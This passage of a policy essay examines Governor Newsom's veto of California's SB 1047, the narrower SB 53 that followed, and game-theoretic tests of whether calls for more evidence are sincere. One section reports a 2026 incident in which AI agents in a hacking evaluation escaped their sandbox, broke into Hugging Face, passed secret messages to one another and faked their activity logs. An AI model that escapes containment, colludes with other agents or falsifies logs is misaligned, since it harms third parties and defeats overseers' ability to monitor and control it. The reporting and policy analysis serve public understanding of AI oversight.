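But missing some dangerous models is a reason to widen the bill. The Legislature could have added a lower threshold for biology models, as President Biden's executive order had, or let an agency designate individual models, as the EU does. SB 1047 already protected employees who warned about a dangerous model of any size. The gap justifies rejecting the bill only if a wider law would be too burdensome or the narrow one would do harm. Newsom suggested both, mentioning the risk of curtailing innovation and warning that a law covering only the largest models could give the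 public "a false sense of security".

The bill could have given the public a false sense of security, but Newsom offered no evidence that it would. The same worry applies to any law that addresses only part of a problem. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that year, on subjects such as deepfakes and labeling, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), and each left most AI risks unaddressed.

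### The setting of use

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, but ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Many harms depend on the setting. Software that ranks job applicants can discriminate whatever its size, and a wrong answer about a drug dose is more serious in a hospital than in a trivia game.

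The setting matters less for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can do so whether its developer sells it for customer service or for research, because users can ask it for other things. A rule against the harmful use would apply only after the model was available, and a terrorist would ignore it. In a line-by-line reply to the veto message, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz added that the bill didn't regulate functions at all. A developer would have had to deal with the risks of the model as a whole, however many businesses used it for ordinary work.

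Deployment makes some difference even to catastrophic risks. A company can block dangerous requests to a model on its own servers, but not once people have downloaded the model. SB 1047 partly allowed for this by having developers take safeguards into account in their testing. A fair version of Newsom's complaint would be that the bill should have given more credit to developers who kept tight control of their models.

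### Science first

Newsom refused to "settle for a solution" that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, but it seems to mean measuring how quickly models gain abilities and projecting when they will become dangerous. He promised such an analysis when he announced the veto, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported, and said he was working on it with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers.

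An analysis like this could help lawmakers set a threshold and decide when to change it. But Newsom didn't say what result would justify a law or when the work would be complete. Casper and colleagues later criticized proposals for research milestones for the same omissions. Much of the data would have to come from developers, and SB 1047 would have required them to record their tests, report incidents and hire auditors. Newsom cited the US AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance as an example of evidence-based work under way. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance.

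Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", called for mandatory safety protocols with enforceable consequences, and accepted that California might need to act without Congress. So he used most of the immaturity argument against this bill, but he didn't conclude that rules should stay voluntary. This makes it harder to see why he rejected the whole bill, since its central duty was to adopt a safety protocol and follow it, which a developer can do without forecasting AI progress.

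Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, had made the argument about measurement in more detail in an August 7 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She called the necessary standards, benchmarks and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped" and wrote that developers had no standardized test to determine with confidence whether their systems could cause a critical harm, yet the bill based liability on nonexistent guidance about such tests. She also thought the bill neglected demonstrated harms such as discrimination and would discourage companies from releasing models for others to download and modify.

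Wiener answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He pointed out that NIST had published a detailed draft on dangerous misuse in July, and that the largest developers had already promised to run safety tests. The bill referred to standards and industry practice in general terms so that its requirements could improve as they did. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until standards were completely clear.

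That last claim is too strong, because Lofgren had asked for standardized evaluations, not perfect ones. But NIST published its first draft on measuring uplift only in November 2026, so even her condition would have meant waiting more than two years.

After the August amendments, Lofgren and fellow House Democrat Anna Eshoo wrote to the Assembly speaker that they still found no "evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). However, they praised the bill's new public reporting requirements and supported its whistleblower protections. They supported duties that need little measurement and opposed the more restrictive parts, as one would expect from people with a real concern about the science. Lofgren's interest in the subject also predated the bill. In December 2023, she and the Science Committee's Republican chairman wrote to NIST about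 its new AI safety institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

Lofgren and Eshoo also raised objections that better evaluations would not have answered. They wanted Congress to handle the issue, feared that the bill would push open-source work out of California, and argued that controls on physical materials would do more to prevent weapons. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren welcomed the decision and repeated that AI rules should be federal and rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

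### When a wrong filter does harm

A better defense of the veto than Newsom's own starts from the shortage of people who can oversee AI. If the law gives a small office a list of large models, the staff will spend their time on that list. If ten models are dangerous and four of them are below the threshold, the staff can catch at most six, however skilled or numerous they are. Legislators who see a busy office may also believe they have dealt with the problem.

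A mistake in California could also spread to other states. Without a federal law, SB 1047 would have set a de facto national standard, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). The Carnegie Endowment notes that California's policies on carbon emissions and digital privacy have long influenced the rest of the country. The worry about precedent was realistic, since New York and Illinois have adopted the 10^26 figure even though SB 1047 failed.

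This defense is a stronger reason to oppose SB 1047 than to oppose a law that only requires disclosure. SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a model, and its $100 million condition prevented the agency from extending the law to models that were cheap to train. A governor who thought dangerous models would soon be cheap to train had a good reason to want that condition changed.

It is less clear that Newsom had a good reason to want no bill. In September 2024, the next generation of very large models was a sensible place to look first for new dangers, and reviewing them wouldn't have prevented the state from adding smaller models later. The defense supports a veto only if signing the narrow bill would have made a better one less likely, perhaps because legislators would have moved on to other subjects. If they would have returned to the issue, Newsom could have signed the bill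 and asked them to fix it, or asked for changes before they voted.

Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* that Newsom's staff never engaged with his office while the bill was going through the Legislature. The same week he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also vetoed a bill to require human operators in driverless trucks, explaining that its supporters had turned down several amendments he had offered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). His SB 1047 veto message doesn't mention offering any amendments.

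### Too weak and too strong

Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two criticisms are compatible, though the statement makes them sound contradictory, because a law can be too strict with the models it covers and too lenient with the ones it leaves out. They are still an odd basis for a veto, since the Legislature could have fixed both faults by easing the duties and widening the coverage.

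Wiener also dismissed any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, saying that leading AI researchers had helped write it. Some of the best-known researchers did support the bill, which *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Their support is evidence that the risks deserved attention, but it doesn't show that 10^26 operations was the right threshold or that anyone could reliably measure an "unreasonable risk".

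Mowshowitz didn't believe that Newsom thought the bill was too narrow. He argued that a lower threshold, or none, would have made a veto more likely. Less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect". Mowshowitz thought it strange to worry about the burden on small companies and then reject a bill because it exempted them. He suggested other explanations: concern about the effect on industry, successful lobbying, and Newsom's presidential ambitions.

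Supporters of the veto didn't treat it as a call for broader regulation either. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, was grateful, saying the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". These reactions show what supporters hoped the veto would do, but Newsom may have had other reasons for issuing it.

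Mowshowitz also used share prices to test the claim that the bill threatened the industry. On September 17, the day of the "chilling effect" remark, the chance that the bill would become law fell from 46% to 20% on the prediction market Polymarket. Shares of large technology companies such as Nvidia didn't visibly react, and they didn't move much after the veto. If investors had expected the bill to seriously damage AI development, Nvidia's shares should have risen. However, the test can't detect modest harm, and it provides little evidence about the effect on startups or open-source developers.

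Mowshowitz argued that regulating uses would be worse for nearly everyone. Small companies that SB 1047 exempted would face a growing list of rules about what their products could do, while developers could still release a catastrophically dangerous model. The second point is stronger than the first. The burden on small companies would depend on how legislators write the rules, but no rule about hiring software will stop someone from misusing a model to make a weapon.

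Mowshowitz didn't rule out that Newsom was sincere. He thought Newsom might have misunderstood the difference between regulating models and regulating uses, or might really have wanted a comprehensive bill. He also reported that Dean Ball, a policy writer, took at least some of what Newsom said as genuine.

### Lobbying and motive

The veto message records the reasons Newsom was willing to give in public. It can't show which of them persuaded him, and it doesn't describe a bill he would have signed.

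On September 17, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, Newsom said that California dominated AI and that he didn't want to lose that, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He also said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, so his interest in evidence came before the veto message. But he stressed competitiveness much more at the conference than in the message, and Bloomberg's report includes nothing about the bill being too narrow.

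Newsom was under heavy pressure from industry. The Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, though this also covered dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a hostile commentary, adds that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a Newsom confidant as a lobbyist.

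Newsom also had political reasons to veto the bill. White and Korte (2024) reported in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that the state budget depended on income tax from the technology industry, and that a presidential candidate would not want to anger the industry's donors. Pelosi, who is close to Newsom, opposed the bill, and many saw this as an attempt to weaken Wiener, a likely rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. A spokesperson for Newsom rejected the idea that he had to treat the industry as either a friend or an enemy.

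But Newsom also faced pressure to sign the bill. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter in favor of it, and Elon Musk supported it. In a poll that Ball helped word neutrally, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, although few voters were paying attention. Newsom had also defied the tech industry before, for example by signing a law restricting addictive social media feeds for children despite objections from the industry's trade groups.

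A cautious official could have vetoed the bill without caring about donors. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, suggested to KQED that Newsom and his staff could not predict the bill's effects and may have thought a veto was safer because so many people in the industry were calling the bill dangerous. That worry about uncertainty would be sincere, but it differs from the concern about small models that Newsom gave in writing.

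Newsom's choice of advisers also made the bill's supporters suspicious. On the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) named Li as one of three experts who would help develop new guardrails. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had an AI startup. But the work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended mandatory incident reporting. That recommendation is hard to explain if Newsom wanted the experts to help him avoid regulation.

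Newsom never had to decide whether to sign the kind of law his veto message seemed to favor. KQED reported that a bill against AI discrimination failed in the Legislature in 2024 after nearly 100 companies opposed it. In September 2025, the legislator who wrote a similar bill held it back amid industry objections, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). Later that month, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold.

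## California's rules after the veto

If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for the reasons he gave, the rules he accepted afterward should have corrected the faults he named. SB 53, which he signed on September 29, 2025, is the best place to check. Wiener wrote both bills, and the expert report Newsom had commissioned came out between the veto and the signing.

### What SB 53 requires

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill targets "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear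 weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

Large frontier developers, those above both the compute and revenue thresholds, must publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold need to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

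None of these duties sets a safety standard, so SB 53 addressed Newsom's complaint about "stringent standards". It did much less to address his complaint that SB 1047 selected models by size instead of risk. The new law kept the compute threshold and added a second measure of size, the company's revenue. It doesn't consider whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, and it still excludes the small, specialized models that worried him. SB 53 could therefore give the public a false sense of security if SB 1047 could have done so.

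A governor could still consistently veto the first bill and sign the second, since a crude filter does less damage when it leads only to paperwork. But Newsom didn't make that distinction in his 2024 veto message. Readers would have expected him to ask for a different way of choosing which models to cover, but a year later he signed a law with the same numerical threshold.

### What legislators took out

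For most of 2025, SB 53 was broader than its final version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 13 ways legislators narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". If those concerns were about immature measurement, the cuts should have fallen on the provisions that required the most measurement.

| Change to SB 53 | Would weak measurement justify it? |
|---|---|
| Dropped independent audits due to start in 2030 | Partly, because auditors lack agreed methods for judging risk |
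| Limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm | Partly, because an injury is easier to establish than a near miss |
| Removed foundation models below the compute threshold | No, if compute is a poor guide to danger |
| Removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers | No, because a threshold that ages badly needs a quick way to change it |
| Raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million | No |
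| Cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million | No |
| Removed contractors from the whistleblower protections | No |

Two of the cuts conflict with the immaturity argument. Anyone who doubts that a threshold of 10^26 operations identifies the dangerous models should want the law to cover some models below it and to let an official revise it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final version replaced the Attorney General's rulemaking power with nonbinding recommendations from the Department of Technology.

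An earlier round of amendments would also have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee's September summary of the bill's duties no longer lists this requirement. The disclosure would have taken developers little effort and would not have depended on benchmarks.

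Newsom's office took part in the negotiations. Wiener said he had worked hard with the governor on a bill that Newsom would sign, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But it would be unfair to attribute all 13 changes to Newsom. Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it outright, and three more, including CalChamber, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

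### The break-in at Hugging Face

The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and its first serious test came that summer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that linked their isolated environment to outside software libraries. They used it to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack and that some left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs.

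OpenAI had no duty to report any of this to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on August 10 that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53 (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He acknowledged that the state knew about this attack and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta because the companies had chosen to disclose them.

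Snow didn't say which threshold he meant. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, responded by listing possible thresholds of compute, spending, 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion of damage. SB 53 has a revenue test but no spending test, and the revenue test doesn't limit the duty to report incidents, which applies to every frontier developer.

The fact that the models are internal doesn't explain the exemption either. The reporting duty covers a developer's frontier models whether or not it has released them, and the law requires the state's reporting form to cover whether an incident involved internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page where developers file reports, also cites their duty to summarize the risks of internal use. The remaining possible explanations are the definition of an incident and the compute threshold.

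The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No sign of harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | Control was lost, but with no known death or injury |
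| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three rows don't meet the definition because nobody was hurt, regardless of how large the models were. This results from the change that limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. A Cal OES spokesperson also pointed to the definition, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

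The last row is harder to judge because agents that fake their own logs are plausibly deceiving their developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower. Only the deception category mentions evaluations, and it excludes those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception itself, while OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking.

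A report would still have been due only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Evaluators can't measure that risk reliably, and the developer judges it first. So the one category that could have covered the attack depends on the kind of risk estimate that critics call too immature for law. The other three apply only after someone has been hurt.

The attack may also have fallen outside the law because all four categories apply only to frontier models. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and no public figure shows whether either exceeded the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Bauer-Kahan said it was no secret that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put a few models above the compute threshold. Both can be right if she meant the harm thresholds, which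 is how Mission Local understood her.

The definition of an incident is therefore the best-supported explanation for the attack as a whole. The compute threshold may be a second explanation, and it could be decisive for the deception category.

### What SB 1047 would have changed

Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's definition of a reportable incident supports him, because it included incidents that increased the risk of critical harm even if nobody was hurt. But the bill would not have covered the attack if the models fell below its compute and cost thresholds. Wiener was running for Congress at the time, and AI safety was one of his campaign issues.

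SB 1047's audits, which would have begun in 2026, might have made more difference. The outside investigators of the attack, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, had only the access OpenAI granted. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behavior in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal mandate could have asked about both. The audits that legislators cut from SB 53 wouldn't have started until 2030, so keeping them wouldn't have helped here.

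California could still sue after an incident, because a lawsuit doesn't need a compute threshold. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued the company in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given its poor security practices. But the state has to learn of an incident before it can sue, and it learned of this one from the companies.

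### Two reviews of the law

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who disclosed the training compute of the company's 2026 models, has said that a recent California review found that relying on the compute threshold kept such incidents out of scope. He may have meant the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*, held on October 27.

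His account can be consistent with the explanation based on harm, since different incidents can fall outside the law for different reasons. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model. She asked whether legislators should lower the threshold now that less capable models were doing dangerous things. A lower threshold would bring more models under the law, but it alone would not make a break-in that injures nobody reportable, except perhaps under the deception category. To make all such break-ins reportable, the Legislature would have to change the definition of an incident.

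The review that SB 53 requires probably won't recommend such a change. Under the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must advise on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it isn't required to advise on the definition of "critical safety incident". The department also stopped accepting public comments on June 1, more than six weeks before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.

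When Mission Local asked about the gap, a Newsom spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true of the final version, since changing these definitions requires another bill. Cal OES can write regulations under the law, but only to designate federal rules and guidance that meet specified conditions.

It is also hard to tell how well the existing duties work. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When she asked whether developers had filed any reports through the state's portal, Snow said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't mention a filing. In February, a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating the law with a new model, which the company denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

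### New York and Illinois

Snow told legislators that New York and Illinois had passed laws very similar to SB 53. Both use SB 53's compute threshold, so they share its main gap. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline helps only with incidents the law covers. The office may matter more because it gives the state permanent staff who can learn the subject.

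### Newsom's orders in 2026

Newsom also acted without the Legislature, issuing an executive order in March 2026 on how the state buys AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the order lacked the analytical basis he had demanded in 2024. He does seem to have held his own order to a lower standard than Wiener's bill, SB 1047. But a procurement order sets conditions for the state's suppliers, which any large customer can do without first settling the science. SB 1047 would have applied even to developers that sold nothing to the state.

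The September 18 order is more revealing because it returned to ideas from the bill Newsom had vetoed. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that it directed state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), published five days later, describes the result more cautiously, as recommendations on independent oversight and a potential "kill switch" for rogue models.

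Two proposals are under consideration. One would require AI companies to embed independent third parties to verify the companies' safety frameworks and assess their safety evaluations. The other would require them to develop an emergency shutoff for frontier models. For now, the agencies have to produce recommendations, and developers have no new duties under either proposal.

Newsom named four people to advise on this work: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and the design of legal systems; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. Nelson said the order was about how to govern AI, not whether to. Reich hoped to speed up the science of testing and evaluation, so at least one adviser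 expects the science and oversight to develop together.

SB 1047 would have required an annual outside audit and the ability to shut a model down. Embedded verifiers would go further than annual audits. Checking that a shutoff works was no harder in 2024 than in 2026, so better measurement can't explain why Newsom became interested in requiring a shutoff.

### Evidence or pressure

One explanation is that Newsom changed his mind because the evidence changed. In 2024 he distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and an autonomous attack on another company demonstrates a risk. He also asked for expert analysis, received it, and signed a bill that the Assembly committee described as an attempt to implement that analysis. An official who sincerely worried about weak evidence might well start with a disclosure law and consider stricter rules after a serious incident.

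The other explanation is that the governor followed political pressure, which shifted at about the same time. In 2024 most of the industry wanted a veto. By September 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, the Attorney General was investigating OpenAI, and critics were blaming the veto for the gap in the law. OpenAI itself had asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), which made a tougher position easier for the governor to take.

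Several of the main facts fit both explanations. Newsom could have signed SB 53 because it matched the experts' advice or because legislators had softened it enough for industry to tolerate. The attack on Hugging Face was both new evidence and a political embarrassment, so the timing of the September order does little to show which explanation is right. The choice of advisers doesn't help much either, since a governor who only wanted to look serious would pick the same kind of people as a governor who was serious.

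The timing slightly favors pressure as the explanation for Newsom's order. Guru testified that in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. That was strong evidence of where capabilities were heading, which was the subject of the "empirical trajectory analysis" Newsom had requested. He ordered audits and a shutoff five months later, after the attack had become a public controversy. In his defense, an attack with a real victim is better evidence of danger than a capability demonstration, and governments rarely act within weeks.

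The compute threshold is harder to reconcile with the veto message's complaint about size. Legislators removed coverage below the threshold and the Attorney General's power to adjust who was covered, but they kept the threshold itself, and Newsom signed the law. Political bargaining easily explains this, while the evidence-based account needs the further assumption that he stopped objecting to a poor criterion for coverage once the duties it triggered were light.

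That addition is plausible, and it suggests that in 2024 he cared more about how heavy the bill's duties were than about how it selected models. A governor can sincerely believe that the science is too weak to justify stopping a release. But if that was his reason, the veto message put too much emphasis on size, and he might also have vetoed a bill that replaced the compute threshold with a perfect test of risk.

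Newsom may never have to show whether he would turn the September proposals into law. His final term ends in early January 2027, within days of the deadline for the Department of Technology's first recommendations, so the next governor will decide what to do with them.

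## Tests that separate a sincere objection from a convenient one

Newsom's conduct after the veto doesn't settle whether he followed the evidence or political pressure, and public statements are usually even less help in judging motive. Casper and colleagues quote three calls for more evidence before governments act and ask readers to guess the source of each. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter to Newsom by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress.

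Quotations from people who sincerely want more evidence are hard to tell apart from those of people playing for time. Casper and colleagues use this resemblance to cast suspicion on the recent calls for evidence, but it also shows how little the wording reveals about motive. Lofgren supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections, which someone playing for time had less reason to do, but a reader couldn't learn that from her quotation.

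### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it doesn't directly help or hurt the speaker. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such statements are worth believing. In its example, a company is filling two jobs, one demanding and one easy, and Sally, an applicant, knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily check her work, she claims high ability whether or not she has it, and the company learns nothing.

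A legislator who hears a developer complain about capability tests often can't tell from the complaint alone whether it is sincere. A developer that wants to avoid a rule benefits from doubts about the tests, deserved or not, so it has reason to make the same complaint as a developer that is sincerely worried.

When a speaker's and listener's interests partly overlap, talk can carry some information, but only in rough categories, as Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a test's unreliability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and a developer wants a legislator to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. An exact figure would be useless, because the developer would add 0.1, the legislator would subtract it, and the developer would then add more.

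The developer can still inform the legislator with two vague messages, calling the test "fairly reliable" when the true value is below 0.3 and "unreliable" when it is above. The legislator's best guess is then the midpoint of the range, either 0.15 or 0.65. If the true value is 0.2, the developer would like the legislator to believe 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the developer does best by admitting that the test is fairly reliable. This admission is more informative than calling it unreliable, because it narrows the possibilities to a range of 0.3 rather than 0.7. If the developer wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the legislator learns nothing from either message.

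Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. A developer's complaint therefore carries some information, but a legislator who wants to know the motive behind it needs to look at what the developer does.

### How much an act should change the estimate

An act is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere objector is more likely to perform it than a convenient one. Suppose a legislator starts out thinking that a developer is equally likely to be either. The developer then endorses a law that would fine it for concealing a serious incident. The legislator guesses that a sincere objector would do this with probability 0.6 and a convenient one with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

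P(sincere, given the act) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%

If the developer declines to endorse the law, the same guesses lower the probability that its objection is sincere from 50% to 33%, because a sincere objector would decline with probability 0.4 and a convenient one with probability 0.8 (0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%). If it gives a speech about immature science, the probability stays at 50%, because either kind of objector would give that speech with probability 0.95.

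Only the ratio between the two guesses matters. Here it is three to one, which turns even odds into three to one. A colleague who thinks a convenient objector would endorse the law with probability 0.5, perhaps for the publicity, would put the chance that the objection is sincere at only 55%. Writing the numbers down at least lets the two legislators see what they disagree about.

A legislator can multiply the ratios for several acts only if the acts are independent, meaning that once the legislator knows the motive, learning of one act doesn't change the probability of the others. Three independent acts, each with a ratio of three, would raise even odds of sincerity to 27 to 1, or 96%. But a company's acts are rarely independent. A developer might join a testing program, announce this in a speech and mention it in a letter to legislators, all because of one decision by its communications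 department. Suppose a sincere developer that joins would also give the speech with probability 0.9, and one whose objection is merely convenient would do so with probability 0.75. The speech then has a ratio of only 1.2. Joining and giving the speech together raise the probability of sincerity to 78%, compared with 75% for joining alone.

### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how an action can convey information when words can't. In Spence's example, an employer can't see which applicants are productive but can see who has an education. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2, regardless of education. The money, time and effort needed for each unit of education add up to 1 for the less productive workers and 0.5 for the more productive ones.

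Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. That education would cost a less productive worker 1.5, leaving 0.5, so they skip it and take the wage of 1. It costs a more productive worker 0.75, leaving 1.25, so they get it, and the employer can tell the groups apart. If it cost both groups 0.75, everyone would get it and the employer would learn nothing. A signal therefore works only if it costs more for people who lack the quality it is meant to show.

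Funding evaluation research is weak evidence that a developer's objection is sincere. A $10 million grant costs the same whether the objection is sincere or convenient. If the grant helps delay regulation by two years, and the delay is worth $1 billion to the company, the developer with the convenient objection has more reason to pay. Supporting a law with real penalties is better evidence, because both developers would bear the cost of complying, but the one with the convenient objection would also lose the freedom it was trying to protect.

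*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on corporate environmental claims, draws a similar line by pointing out that any company can publish a net-zero pledge, but its communications team can't shut down a coal boiler. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI by how they burden the sender. A public promise hurts the sender only if it backs down, a testing facility costs money at the start, and continuing inspections cost money later. Some investments cost money at the start but can pay for themselves over time. These distinctions help in comparing promises, but they don't establish that any of these signals would be more expensive for a convenient objector than for a sincere one.

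### The tobacco industry

Tobacco is the standard case of convenient doubt because outsiders eventually saw the companies' private documents. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced a series of articles in the medical journal JAMA, drew on documents from an anonymous source, Congress and a former officer of British American Tobacco. This paper and later work let historians compare what the companies told the public with what they knew.

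Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007) recounts that the industry turned in 1953 to Hill & Knowlton, already the most influential public relations firm in the United States. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John W. Hill, the firm's head, convinced the tobacco companies' chief executives that they should support science instead of shunning it. In 1954 the companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which helped them amplify skeptics and keep a controversy going among scientists.

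Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, according to the case study in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They backed research organizations that would call for more studies. When the government first required a warning on cigarette packs in 1966, the companies lobbied to keep it to a single line, and they opposed a South Dakota bill that would have added a skull and crossbones. The phrase "Doubt is our product" comes from a 1969 document in which the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson proposed making the industry's case in cigarette advertisements, according to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*.

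The tobacco industry later tried to change the rules of evidence. In the 1990s Philip Morris used lawyers and public relations firms to build a "sound science" program, and recruited other industries to hide its own role. Ong and Glantz (2001), in *Constructing "sound science" and "good epidemiology*," found that its European plans included "good epidemiological practices" that would have made it impossible to conclude that secondhand smoke causes disease. Between 1994 and 2000, seemingly independent seminars promoted such practices in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China. All of them were connected to Philip Morris, according to UCSF (2001), Glantz's university.

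This kind of doubt delayed regulation. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe a Philip Morris strategy called "sand in the gears", which held up the US Environmental Protection Agency's risk assessment of secondhand smoke for two and a half years, until December 1992.

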